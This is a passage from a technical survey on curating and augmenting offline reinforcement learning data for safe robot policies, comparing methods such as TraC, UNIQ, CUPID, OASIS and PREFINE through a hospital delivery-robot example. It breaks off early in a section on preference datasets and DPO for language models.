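where R is its return, R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns in the whole log (here 1 and 10), and δ is the smallest weight allowed. With δ = 0.5, run C gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 7/9 = 0.89. For the safe runs in the set to avoid, TraC replaces the fraction with 1 minus the fraction, so the least productive runs weigh the most. Unsafe runs all weigh 1, whatever their return.

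| Trajectory | Return | Cost | Use in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | avoid | 1.00 |
| B | 9 | 4 | avoid | 1.00 |
| C | 8 | 1 | imitate | 0.89 |
| D | 7 | 2 | imitate | 0.83 |
| E | 6 | 0 | imitate | 0.78 |
| F | 4 | 0 | none | – |
| G | 3 | 1 | avoid | 0.89 |
| H | 1 | 0 | avoid | 1.00 |

H weighs as much as A, so TraC treats a slow, harmless run as just as undesirable as one with five near-collisions. Few hospitals would agree. Setting y to 0 removes the problem, and Gong and colleagues did so in two of their three families of tasks. The limit also makes D, with two near-collisions, an example to imitate, while a run with three would be an example to avoid and would weigh the same as a run with thirty.

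### Training the policy as a classifier

TraC first clones the whole log to get a reference policy, π_ref. It then adjusts a copy of that policy, π, so that π can tell the two sets apart. The score of a trajectory τ is

ψ(τ) = the sum over its steps t of γᵗ · α · ln(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ))

which is the discounted sum of the advantages in the regret formula. A positive score means that, on balance, π favours the recorded actions more than the reference policy does. The function σ(ψ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ψ)) turns the score into a probability that the trajectory belongs in the set to imitate. Training then minimises the total of

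- −λ_d · w · ln σ(ψ) for each trajectory to imitate;
- −λ_u · w · ln(1 − σ(ψ)) for each trajectory to avoid.

At the start, π equals π_ref, so every score is 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of each action in a ten-step stretch of C. With α = 0.2 and no discounting, the stretch's score rises to 0.2 × 10 × ln 2 = 1.39, which gives a probability of 0.80. Halving the probability of each action in a similar stretch of A gives a score of −1.39 and a probability of 0.20.

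A simpler objective would raise the log-probability of good actions and lower that of bad ones. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training could improve that objective forever by pushing the probability of a single bad action towards zero. In TraC, the push away from a bad trajectory is proportional to σ(ψ). For the stretch of A, σ(ψ) falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and keeps falling as the policy learns to avoid those actions.

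The constants λ_d and λ_u balance the two sets. They add up to 1 and satisfy

λ_d · N_d / (λ_u · N_u) = η

where N_d and N_u are the numbers of trajectories to imitate and to avoid. With three and four trajectories and η = 0.25, one of the experimental settings, λ_d is 0.25 and λ_u is 0.75. Before the individual weights, each run to avoid then counts three times as much as each run to imitate.

Long trajectories are hard to score as a whole, so on the driving tasks TraC trains on segments a quarter as long. Each segment takes the label of the trajectory it came from, so a segment in which nothing went wrong is still treated as behavior to avoid if the full trajectory was labeled that way.

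### What TraC achieved on 38 tasks

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on the 38 tasks that Liu, Guo and colleagues assembled, with three cost limits for each task. TraC stayed within the limit on 34 tasks, three more than behaviour cloning trained only on the safe trajectories. In the averages below, a cost of 1 equals the limit, and reward is scaled so that the lowest return in the data is about 0 and the highest is 1.

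| Family of tasks | Safe cloning: reward | Safe cloning: cost | TraC: reward | TraC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and speed limits (21) | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Running and circling (8) | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Driving (9) | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

TraC shows the clearest benefit on the driving tasks. Policies cloned from the safe runs drove too cautiously, and TraC earned nearly three times their reward at about the same cost. In the first family of tasks, TraC's gain in reward is small and its average cost is higher. On a half-cheetah with a speed limit, TraC incurred 2.5 times the cost limit, while the policy cloned from the safe runs incurred about half the limit.

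The best sizes for the two sets depended on the task. For a four-legged robot running in circles, raising x lowered the cost without changing the reward, and the cost was lowest when y was 0. In a driving task, raising either x or y lowered both reward and cost. The weights mattered much less. Across three tasks, varying δ between 0 and 1 changed the reward by at most 0.09 and never pushed the cost over the limit. A curator should therefore spend more time deciding where to split the log than how to weight it.

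Gong and colleagues also trained on each set by itself, but using both sets worked best. The set to imitate gave good rewards and fairly low costs. The set to avoid gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because training a policy only to move away from A and B does not teach it to move towards C.

The reference policy matters too. When Gong and colleagues replaced it with one that gave every action equal probability, the circling four-legged robot went from just under its limit to 4.7 times that limit. Results on the other seven tasks in that family barely changed.

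### Deleting bad records or learning from them

Deleting A and B is simple, but the hospital loses its clearest records of harm, and training can no longer distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones.

Deleting a whole run can also remove a recovery. Suppose that in run B the robot swerves around a trolley, gets wedged beside a patient's bed, and backs out slowly. That may be the only recording of how to leave such a place safely. If the run is deleted, small errors can still take the trained robot there, and it will have no example to follow. Deleting only the costly moments, as Li and colleagues did, keeps the recovery but removes the steps that connect it to the rest of the run.

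Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, keep the bad records and train a policy to behave as differently from them as possible. The curator supplies a set of trajectories labelled as bad and a larger, unlabelled log that may contain anything. UNIQ first estimates, for each combination of situation and action, the ratio

share of the bad records / share of the unlabelled log

If taking blind corners at speed makes up 8 per cent of the bad records and 2 per cent of the log, its ratio is 4. If slowing down there makes up 1 per cent of the bad records and 4 per cent of the log, its ratio is 0.25. UNIQ then fits a value function that implies low rewards where the ratio is high. It trains the policy to imitate the actions in the unlabelled log, weighting each record by the exponential of its advantage under that value function, so that actions typical of the bad runs count for less.

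Hoang and colleagues tested this in simulated navigation, using an unlabelled log of 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories.

| Task | Return: cloning the log | Return: UNIQ | Cost: cloning the log | Cost: UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 27.1 | 23.4 | 48.8 | 27.1 |
| Car, reach a goal | 34.1 | 27.9 | 52.0 | 31.0 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 29.2 | 10.3 | 118.7 | 19.1 |
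| Car, press buttons | 21.0 | 5.1 | 191.4 | 65.8 |

On the goal tasks, UNIQ removed at least 40 per cent of the harm and reduced the return by less than a fifth. On the button tasks it removed more of the harm, but the return fell by 65 and 76 per cent. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the unsafe actions there leaves no high-return options. They also acknowledge that a bad trajectory may contain good actions, which UNIQ doesn't extract. This would be a problem for Run A, because most of what the robot did during its ten deliveries endangered nobody.

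In a further test on two tasks, UNIQ had a lower cost than a behaviour-cloning policy trained only on safe demonstrations. This suggests that deleting unsafe demonstrations discards useful information. Increasing the number of labelled unsafe demonstrations from 25 to 500 generally lowered the cost further.

### Selecting the records that help training most

A record can be safe and successful and still teach the policy little. Other methods therefore look at what each record contributes to training.

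Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer May Be Better*, look for a small subset that would train a value function in almost the same way as the full dataset. Each record has a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which training on it would change the network's parameters. Suppose five near-identical corridor runs each have the gradient (1, 0) and a single run through the kitchen has (0, 1). Their total is (5, 1). One corridor run with a weight of 5 and the kitchen run with a weight of 1 give the same total, so two records can replace six. The method, ReDOR, adds one trajectory at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining difference between the subset's total gradient and the full dataset's. It also favours trajectories with high returns.

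On six maze tasks for a four-legged robot, training on ReDOR's subsets produced an average score of 71.8, compared with 63.0 for the full dataset and 40.7 for random subsets of the same size. The robot has to join parts of different trajectories to reach its goal, and random deletion can remove the only link between them. On the half-cheetah, ReDOR selected records of every skill but relatively few of falling, which Yang and colleagues think helps explain its higher scores. Those scores don't show whether the robot also became worse at recovering from a fall.

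Abolfazli, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation*, assume that the curator has a small dataset of better behaviour to use as a target. They value each trajectory in the larger log as

value = e^(−D) · return

where D measures how far the policy in training differs from a policy associated with the target data. If the hospital's target data came from its most careful porters, D might be 1 for run A and 0.2 for run C. Their values would then be 3.7 and 6.5, so C would rank higher despite its lower return. The formula misbehaves if penalties make the returns negative, because a larger D then raises the value.

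Abolfazli and colleagues mixed nine parts of weaker data with one part of better data. Their full method, which also adjusts the rewards, beat the next best alternative by 28 to 95 per cent in seven of eight combinations of robot and learning method, and tied in the eighth.

### Tracing a policy's behaviour back to its demonstrations

*Influence functions* estimate how a trained model would change if one training record counted for slightly more, without retraining the model. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find the demonstrations that best help a policy predict a few approved examples. In practice, it compares gradients, and a record scores well if training on it would change the network in the same direction as training on an approved example.

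Lee and colleagues' method, QoQ, scores each moment by its closest match among the approved examples. Suppose a moment when the robot slows at a corner matches one approved example at 0.9 and nine others, which show the robot using lifts, at 0. QoQ would score it 0.9, whereas averaging the matches would give only 0.09, even though the moment is an excellent example of slowing down. QoQ then averages the scores over each trajectory to choose which whole trajectories to keep. When Lee and colleagues selected single moments instead, they got too many of the robot grasping things and too few of it reaching for them.

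One test of QoQ used 100 successful and 100 failed attempts by a simulated arm to put a can in a bin. Using ten approved successes, QoQ picked out the successful attempts almost perfectly. The resulting policy succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the best alternative method. With a real arm grasping a banana, the figures were 87 and 57 per cent. QoQ can also use failures by lowering the score of any demonstration that resembles them.

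In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) judge demonstrations by their effect on how well the trained policy performs. They train a policy on all the data, run it 25 to 100 times, and score each run as 1 for success or −1 for failure. They then use influence functions to trace the actions in those runs to the demonstrations that made them more likely. Running the policy isn't offline, so a hospital would want to do it in a simulator.

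The trial runs can reveal problems that the records don't show. In one test, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. It succeeded in every demonstration, sliding the bin into place in two-thirds of them and picking it up first in the rest. The team then changed how weight was distributed in the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations slid the bin every time and never succeeded. After CUPID rebalanced the data, the policy succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of runs. Filtering by return couldn't have helped, because every demonstration had the same return.

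Agia and colleagues also found that conventional ratings of demonstrations were unreliable for selecting training data. Another method selected demonstrations with higher quality ratings, but CUPID's selections produced policies that were at least as successful.

### What each method means by quality

| Method | A good record is one that | How harm can affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Episode filtering | earned more reward than average | through the reward |
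| TraC | stayed within the limit and had a high return | through the cost limit |
| UNIQ | is unlike the runs labelled as bad | through the choice of bad runs |
| ReDOR | preserves the training signal and had a high return | through the reward |
| Trajectory valuation | had a high return and suits the target data | through the reward and the target data |
| QoQ | helps to predict approved demonstrations | through the choice of demonstrations |
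| CUPID | makes trial runs succeed | through the definition of success |

Except for those in TraC and UNIQ, the experiments measured quality by task return or task success. Neither measures human values unless someone puts those values into the reward or the examples. Filtering by such a score can keep trajectories with unwanted behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

Several of the methods could be used with a better definition of success. The hospital could count a CUPID trial as a success only if the robot delivered on time and stayed within the cost limit. It could give QoQ ten runs that patients had approved, instead of the ten fastest. The choice of those ten runs would then deserve as much debate as the cost limit, because they determine which other records stay in the dataset.

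### Reweighting and its limits

A curator can reweight weak records instead of deleting them. Abolfazli and colleagues describe Harness, a 2023 method that samples high-return trajectories more often, as if a better behaviour policy had produced the data. They object that it may neglect good moments inside low-return trajectories. Adding Harness to ordinary offline training improved the total score in four of the eight combinations they tested and lowered it in the other four.

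Reweighting by return alone also repeats the original mistake. If the hospital weights each run by e^R, then A gets 63 per cent of the total weight and B gets 23 per cent. The weighted average is 4.3 near-collisions. A useful check on any set of weights is the *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it is 2.1, so the eight runs carry about as much information as two.

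Weights that account for harm work much better. If the hospital subtracts 2 from the return for each near-collision before taking the exponential, the weighted log averages 6.8 deliveries and 0.5 near-collisions, compared with 6 and 1.6 in the original log.

This works only because the log contains C and E. If it held only A and B, every weighting would average between four and five near-collisions, so a policy that imitates whole runs could not meet a limit of 2. Value learning can sometimes do better by joining the harmless parts of different runs, but the log must still contain those parts. If no recording shows the robot waiting for a patient with a walking frame, the hospital has to add or generate one.

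A single good record isn't much better than none. If one run in a thousand shows the right behaviour, increasing its weight a thousandfold makes it about half of the training data. The policy may then also learn incidental details of that run, such as a detour around a chair that was there that day.

### Choosing a method and noticing over-filtering

The best method depends mostly on what the hospital already has. If it has reliable counts of near-collisions, it should first split the log by the limit. Cloning the safe runs is the easiest option to audit, and TraC is worth the extra work if cloning produces a robot that is too cautious. If the hospital has incident reports but no labels for the rest of its log, UNIQ suits it better. QoQ needs only ten or twenty approved runs, and CUPID needs a simulator that the hospital trusts. ReDOR is useful for shrinking a large dataset, but only after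 a safety filter has removed or marked the dangerous runs.

It is harder to know in advance how much to remove. On one task Agia and colleagues tried, about 15 per cent of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while on another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Lee and colleagues recommend trying selections of several sizes, because small ones reduce coverage.

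The clearest sign of over-filtering is a policy that does worse than one trained on the full log. Abolfazli and colleagues saw this in all eight of their combinations with CUORL, an earlier selection method they tested for comparison. The curator should also train a policy on a random subset of the same size. If it does as well as the policy trained on the filtered data, the filter's choices aren't helping.

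Another test that takes little work is to repeat the selection with different random seeds. Lee and colleagues did this three times with demonstrations of a robot moving various objects, and measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. QoQ scored 0.77. A competing method that compared situations and actions by similarity scored 0.33, and the policy trained on its selection succeeded only 20 per cent of the time.

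The hospital should also count the runs from each ward, shift and patient group before and after filtering. Deliveries take longer where patients walk slowly, so filtering by return will tend to remove runs from those wards first. The robot would then have the fewest examples of how to behave around the patients it could most easily hurt.

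## Adding behaviour that the records lack

Filtering and reweighting only help if the log has some good runs. A log with only A and B is productive but dangerous, and one with only E, F and H is harmless but slow. In either case, the hospital has to record new behaviour or make new records from existing ones.

### Tempting and conservative logs

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) calls a dataset *tempting* or *conservative* after the policies that produced it. Both terms are defined relative to the optimal policy, which has the highest expected return of all policies whose expected cost is within the limit. A tempting policy has a higher expected return than the optimal policy, so its expected cost must exceed the limit. A conservative policy has a lower expected return and a lower expected cost than the optimal policy.

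If the hospital applies its limit of 2 to each run, C is the best of the eight, with 8 deliveries and one near-collision. A and B are tempting, and E, F and H are conservative. D and G fit neither definition, because they deliver less than C without causing less harm.

Pessimism pulls the policy towards the log, so a tempting log tends to produce a dangerous robot and a conservative log a slow one. Yao and colleagues bound the effect on cost:

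|V(π) − V(π*)| ≤ (2 · C_max / (1 − γ)) · (D_s + D_a)

Here V is a policy's expected discounted cost, π is the learned policy, π* is the optimal one, and C_max is the highest possible cost of a single step. D_s measures how much the states in the dataset differ from those the optimal policy would visit, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. D_a measures, on the same scale, how much the learned policy's actions differ from the optimal ones. The more the data and the learned actions differ from the best safe behaviour, the further the learned policy's cost can be from the optimal policy's.

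With C_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 20, so two distances of 0.05 allow at most 2 extra units of discounted cost. If the distances add up to more than 0.5, the bound exceeds 10, the highest discounted cost any policy could have, and is no longer useful to the hospital. The derivation also assumes that the states the learned policy visits lie somewhere between those in the data and the optimal ones. The bound is a good reason to move the data towards safe and productive behaviour, but it is a weak guarantee for any particular robot.

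### Generating records to order

Yao and colleagues first tried reweighting, which worked on a log with full coverage and failed on a tempting one. Their method, OASIS, replaces the log with generated records:

1. It cuts the log into short sequences of states and attaches to each its return and cost. A *diffusion model*, the kind of network often used to generate images, learns to restore these sequences after training has added random noise to them. Training hides the return and cost for some sequences, so the model learns to work with and without them.
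2. To generate a sequence, the curator requests a low cost and a high return. The model starts from a recorded state followed by noise and removes the noise step by step, exaggerating the effect of the request. If it would make a correction of 2 without the request and 3 with it, a guidance strength of 2 makes the correction 4.
3. A second network infers which action would lead from each generated state to the next.
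4. Two more networks, trained on the original log, label each step with a reward and a cost.
5. An existing offline method, BCQ-Lag, trains a policy on the generated records under the cost limit.

The tests used a simulated ball, car and drone. Each had to run fast in one direction or travel in a circle without crossing a boundary, and the running tasks also had a speed limit. All the logs were tempting. In the table, a cost of 1 is the maximum allowed. FISOR, which also uses a diffusion model, was the safest of the eight rival methods.

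| Task | BCQ-Lag on the log: reward | Cost | FISOR: reward | Cost | OASIS: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Car, run | 0.96 | 2.31 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Drone, run | 0.76 | 5.19 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Ball, circle | 0.76 | 2.62 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Car, circle | 0.79 | 3.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
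| Drone, circle | 0.88 | 3.90 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

OASIS was the only method whose average cost stayed within the limit on all six tasks. BCQ-Lag broke the limit on every task when it trained on the original log, so the improvement came from the data. The circling results are impressive, but the drone barely performed its running task, with a reward of 0.13. On the car's running task, three other methods earned more reward than OASIS while staying within the limit.

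The averages also hide some violations. On the car's circling task, the cost over three training runs had a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.59, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that eliminating violations remains hard when the demonstrations are imperfect.

They also report that OASIS learned a good policy for the circling ball from a generated dataset less than 2 per cent of the usual size, while other methods got much worse when trained on small random samples of the log. The result shows that a few well-chosen records can be enough to train a policy. But because OASIS's generator had learned from the log before producing its small dataset, the result doesn't show that a hospital with a small log can use OASIS.

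### Asking for nine deliveries

Suppose the hospital requests a return of 9 at a cost of 2 or less. No recorded run achieves this, because the best safe run made 8 deliveries. Even a policy that mixes whole runs of A and C averages only 8.5 within the limit.

Stitching could still make the requested result possible. Suppose the first half of run A contains 5 deliveries and 1 near-collision, and the second half of run C contains 4 deliveries and 1 near-collision. If the robot can get from the middle of A to the middle of C, the combined run has 9 deliveries and 2 near-collisions. But if the near-collisions in A are spread evenly over the run and come from the robot's speed, no such combination exists. The generator produces a sequence in either case because it has no way to reject a request.

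The learned labels may then hide the failure. Suppose the cost model misses one dangerous run in ten and never raises a false alarm, and the hospital keeps only the runs labelled as safe. If 100 of 1,000 generated runs are dangerous, it keeps 910, of which 10 are dangerous. If the request was unrealistic and 900 of the 1,000 are dangerous, it keeps 190, of which 90 are dangerous. The cost model's miss rate is the same in both cases, and every run kept is labelled as safe, so checking either dataset with the same cost model will find nothing wrong.

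Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy trained on OASIS's data can exceed the limit. The bound has terms for errors in the generated states, the inferred actions and the policy's training, but none for errors in the cost labels. They can leave those out because they assume that some request makes the generator produce roughly the states an optimal policy would visit. The hospital doesn't know whether its request for 9 does this. The inferred actions are another weak point. *ASTRO* (2025) describes how small errors in planned states lead to wrong actions, and how these errors compound until the actions no longer match the states. The method in *ASTRO* plans the actions first and then predicts the states they lead to.

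### Joining recordings with a verifier

Ren, Hou and Song (2026), in *NEEDLEWORK*, add only short joins between recorded moments, using camera recordings of robot arms. One network proposes a sequence of actions to get from a moment in one recording to a moment in another. A second network, the *verifier*, predicts whether those actions would get there and in how many steps. Both learn from short stretches of the recordings, where the actions and their results are known. Ren and colleagues keep a join between two successful recordings only if it shortens the task:

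steps saved = steps left in the first recording − (steps in the join + steps left in the second)

If a recording has 60 steps left, adding a five-step join to a point 40 steps from the end of another recording saves 15 steps. Joining failed recordings to successful ones also gives the policy examples of recovery.

On a real robot, the method raised success by 24 percentage points at folding sweaters and 18 at racking dishes, compared with the best alternative for each task. In one simulated task, success fell from 53 to 20 per cent when the same number of joins were added without the verifier. Even among accepted joins, only 61 to 78 per cent ended within 5 cm of their target. Ren and colleagues limit the effect of these errors by keeping the original recordings and ending each new training example where the join ends.

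An error of 5 cm matters little when the object is a sweater, but more when it is a patient's foot. The method also values a join only if it leads to success in fewer steps, so it could favour squeezing past a patient, which is often the quickest way down a corridor. A hospital would also have to count near-collisions on both sides of the join.

### Comparing recorded actions with the policy's own

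In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) add alternative actions to the records but leave the recorded states unchanged. They start with a policy cloned from high-return runs, regardless of their safety, and collect 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. At each recorded state, the current policy proposes an action. The recorded action counts as better than the proposed one if the run was safe, and worse if it was unsafe. A loss adapted from direct preference optimization raises the probability of the better action in each pair, and the policy also learns to imitate the actions in the safe runs.

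The results are the recorded states with different actions attached, although Verma and colleagues call them counterfactual trajectories. PREFINE never predicts where the new actions would lead, so it can't mispredict their outcomes, but it can easily mislabel which action is better. If the policy already slows down at blind corners, its proposal is as good as the porter's, but the pair still marks it as worse. Even the harmless actions in run A would count as worse than whatever the policy proposed.

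Verma and colleagues found that the share of false labels fell during training from about 70 to 62 per cent on the half-cheetah task and from 54 to 38 per cent on the walker task. When they took the alternative actions from similar recorded states where possible, more labels were still false at the end, 75 per cent on the half-cheetah and 60 per cent on the walker. The imitation term keeps these noisy pairs from ruining the policy, and the return dropped sharply without it.

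PREFINE was tested on 12 tasks from the collection by Liu and colleagues. The results are averages over those tasks, and a cost of 1 is equal to the limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Cloning the safe runs | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| Preference learning without the imitation term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
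| CPQ | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

The only violation was by a circling car, which incurred 1.23 times the cost limit. PREFINE's average reward was a quarter lower than the starting policy's, and on one task it fell from 0.95 to 0.41, although Verma and colleagues describe the method as keeping that policy's performance. Its advantage over cloning may also be smaller than reported. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, a clone of 100 safe half-cheetah runs incurred 4.1 times the cost limit, while Gong and colleagues' clone of the safe runs incurred about half the limit on the same robot.

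PREFINE's training uses no numerical costs, although the experimenters used recorded costs to sort the runs into safe and unsafe. A hospital without cost labels could ask raters to sort the runs instead, which is manageable for 120 runs.

### Reusing records made for other purposes

If the robot sets out for Ward 7 and ends up at Ward 5, the run failed, but it shows how to reach Ward 5. *Goal relabelling* changes the goal attached to a trajectory and recalculates its rewards. As *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains, this works because the goal doesn't affect what happens after each action. That might not hold in a hospital, where staff may keep the lift open for a robot whose screen shows it is going to intensive care.

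The most common form of relabelling, *hindsight experience replay*, replaces the goal with a state that the trajectory did reach. *Stitching Sub-Trajectories with Conditional Diffusion Model for Goal-Conditioned Offline RL* (2024) points out that a run from the pharmacy to Ward 5 can't be relabelled as a run to Ward 9, even if another run goes from Ward 5 to Ward 9. An exact state can also be too strict a goal, because it includes the robot's battery charge and parking angle. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) lets the operator choose which variables define success, so one trained policy can serve several definitions.

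*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) shows that relabelling a run with its final state is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. This relabelling assumes that the robot was trying to reach the place where it ended up. The assumption is harmless when the run ended at a ward, but a run that ended with the robot wedged beside a bed becomes a successful demonstration of blocking a bed. The curator should therefore list the goals that relabelling may use and keep the record of near-collisions with every relabelled run.

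Curators can also relabel costs. A sequence model asked for a cost of exactly 2 can learn only from run D. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relabels every safe trajectory with a cost equal to the limit, which would let the model learn from all six safe runs.

The hospital may also have thousands of runs in which the same robot collected laundry, none labelled with delivery rewards. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that giving every unlabelled record the lowest possible reward, usually zero, often works better than predicting the missing rewards. The extra records reduce sampling error, but zeros that are wrong introduce bias.

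The bias from counting unlabelled records as zero reward depends on how evenly the labels are spread. If a quarter of the records of every action have labels, every average reward shrinks to a quarter and the ranking stays the same. Uneven labels can change the ranking. If the careful route is worth 2 and a quarter of its records have labels, while the fast route is worth 1 and all of its records have labels, the averages become 0.5 and 1, and the fast route looks better. Yu and colleagues expect the method to help when the labelled runs are good and the unlabelled ones mediocre, or when the task is long and there are far more unlabelled runs than labelled ones.

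Missing costs need the opposite treatment, because zero is the worst reward in this scheme but the best cost. Entering zero near-collisions for unchecked laundry runs would label every reckless moment as safe. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves, for a simplified class of problems, that unlabelled data can reveal how the environment behaves but cannot reduce uncertainty about the reward. The same should be true of cost. The laundry runs can show how the robot moves through a crowded corridor, but someone still has to judge whether it passed too close to people.

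### Checking the added records

The first check on a generated record is whether it is physically possible. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) generates videos of robot arms. Some of these videos show impossible joint positions, or contact between objects that are at different depths. It infers the actions from the videos, replays them in a physics simulator and filters out those that fail. Across seven test settings, one kind of policy succeeded on average 9 per cent of the time when trained on a small real dataset, 43 per cent when trained on the generated data and 53 per cent when trained on both.

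Checking each step separately can miss errors that add up. Ten steps that each drift 3 cm to the left may look normal individually but leave the robot inside a wall. In *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) therefore compare the last few steps of a generated run with stretches of the real recordings. If the nearest real stretches are too far away, they discard the newest step and end the run. On the half-cheetah, this distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual error. The usual warning sign, disagreement between several models, had a correlation of only 0.31 and barely changed while the error grew more than fourfold over ten steps. With a tenth of the usual recordings, the method raised the policy's score from about 67 to 88, compared with 93 for the full dataset.

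A filter can keep some new behaviour while removing errors. In *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), filtering cut the error in a simulated cheetah's generated movements by about two-thirds and kept some physically valid states that the log lacked. The resulting policy scored 54.7 points higher than one trained on the unfiltered records.

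The labels need a separate check, because a physically accurate run can still have the wrong reward or cost. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced such a failure in an online method that trains on 95 per cent generated data. One network predicted both the next state and the reward, and the difference in scale between the two kept the network from learning the rewards. For a humanoid learning to stand, it predicted rewards near zero when the real ones were much higher, and the policy stayed no better than random. Two related methods that reject or penalise uncertain records failed in the same way. Scaling the two predictions separately, and predicting the next state directly instead of the change in state, fixed the original method on five of the seven tasks where it had failed.

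A hospital can catch this sort of error by testing its reward and cost models on real records held out of training. That test gives little evidence of how the models perform in generated situations unlike those in the log, so people should also label a sample of the generated runs without seeing the models' labels. The sample should include the runs with the highest predicted returns, where errors are most likely.

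Finally, the hospital should train one policy on the real data alone and another with the generated records added. Adding generated data can produce the better policy. *FaST* (2026) generates ten possible actions for each generated state and keeps the one with the highest estimated advantage. Its policies beat those trained on real data in 11 of 12 tests with mediocre or mixed logs, by 8.9 points on average. But realistic records aren't always useful. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) replaced half of 200 real recordings of a robot hand with generated versions, and one policy's average score on the physical robot fell from 0.731 to 0.694. Ren and colleagues gained at most four percentage points when their original demonstrations were already nearly optimal.

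These comparisons measured task performance, so a hospital would also have to compare near-collisions. Even with the checks, generated runs can't fill every gap. If no recording shows a patient with a walking frame, a generated run with one would fail Kim and Sreenath's test, and a cost model trained without examples of walking frames can't be trusted to label it. The hospital has to record that behaviour, with a porter steering the robot and a volunteer using the frame.

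## Choosing preference pairs for language models

Suppose the hospital also wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. The training data consists of prompts, each with two responses and a label showing which one a rater chose. Training on this data is also offline reinforcement learning, because raters don't judge any new responses from the model during training.

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) applied methods from robotics and games almost unchanged. They used a reward model to score about 100,000 stored responses, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters in three ways: filtering out low-scoring responses, reweighting the responses by score, or writing the score into the prompt, as in a Decision Transformer. The last method worked best, and the offline methods needed about 12 per cent of the computing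 resources of the usual online one. When the prompt requested a score of 5, the model gave sensible advice on managing time, but when it requested −5, the model answered the same question with a line about writing Python code.

Like contrastive preference learning, direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. DPO is now a very common way to train on stored preference pairs.

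### How a reward becomes a ratio of probabilities

The usual objective rewards a policy π for good responses and charges it for departing from a reference model π_ref, which is normally the same model before preference training. For a prompt x and a response y, it is to

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

A larger β makes departures more expensive, which is a form of pessimism.

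Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x)

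The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

loss = −ln σ(β · [log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response])

Here a log-ratio is ln(π / π_ref), and σ is the function that TraC uses to turn a score into a probability.

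Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response about one-twentieth as likely. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. This implies a 62 per cent chance that a rater would pick the chosen response, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, the implied chance was 50 per cent and the loss was 0.69.

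The update from each pair has a weight of 1 minus the implied chance, which here is 0.38. If the log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.62. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels. These pairs change the model most, which helps if the label is right and does harm if it is wrong.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5, although the chosen response has become less likely than before training. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones nobody has judged.

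### What the public datasets contain

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They trained the same models on each dataset with the same settings, then averaged the models' scores on 14 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. Training on TuluDPO, by far the largest of the five datasets, produced the highest average score.

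A Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated the quality of each prompt on a scale from very poor to excellent. In four of the datasets, more than three-quarters of the prompts were good or excellent, while in HelpSteer 35 per cent were average or worse. A separate reward model scored both responses to each prompt, to check whether the chosen one received the higher score.

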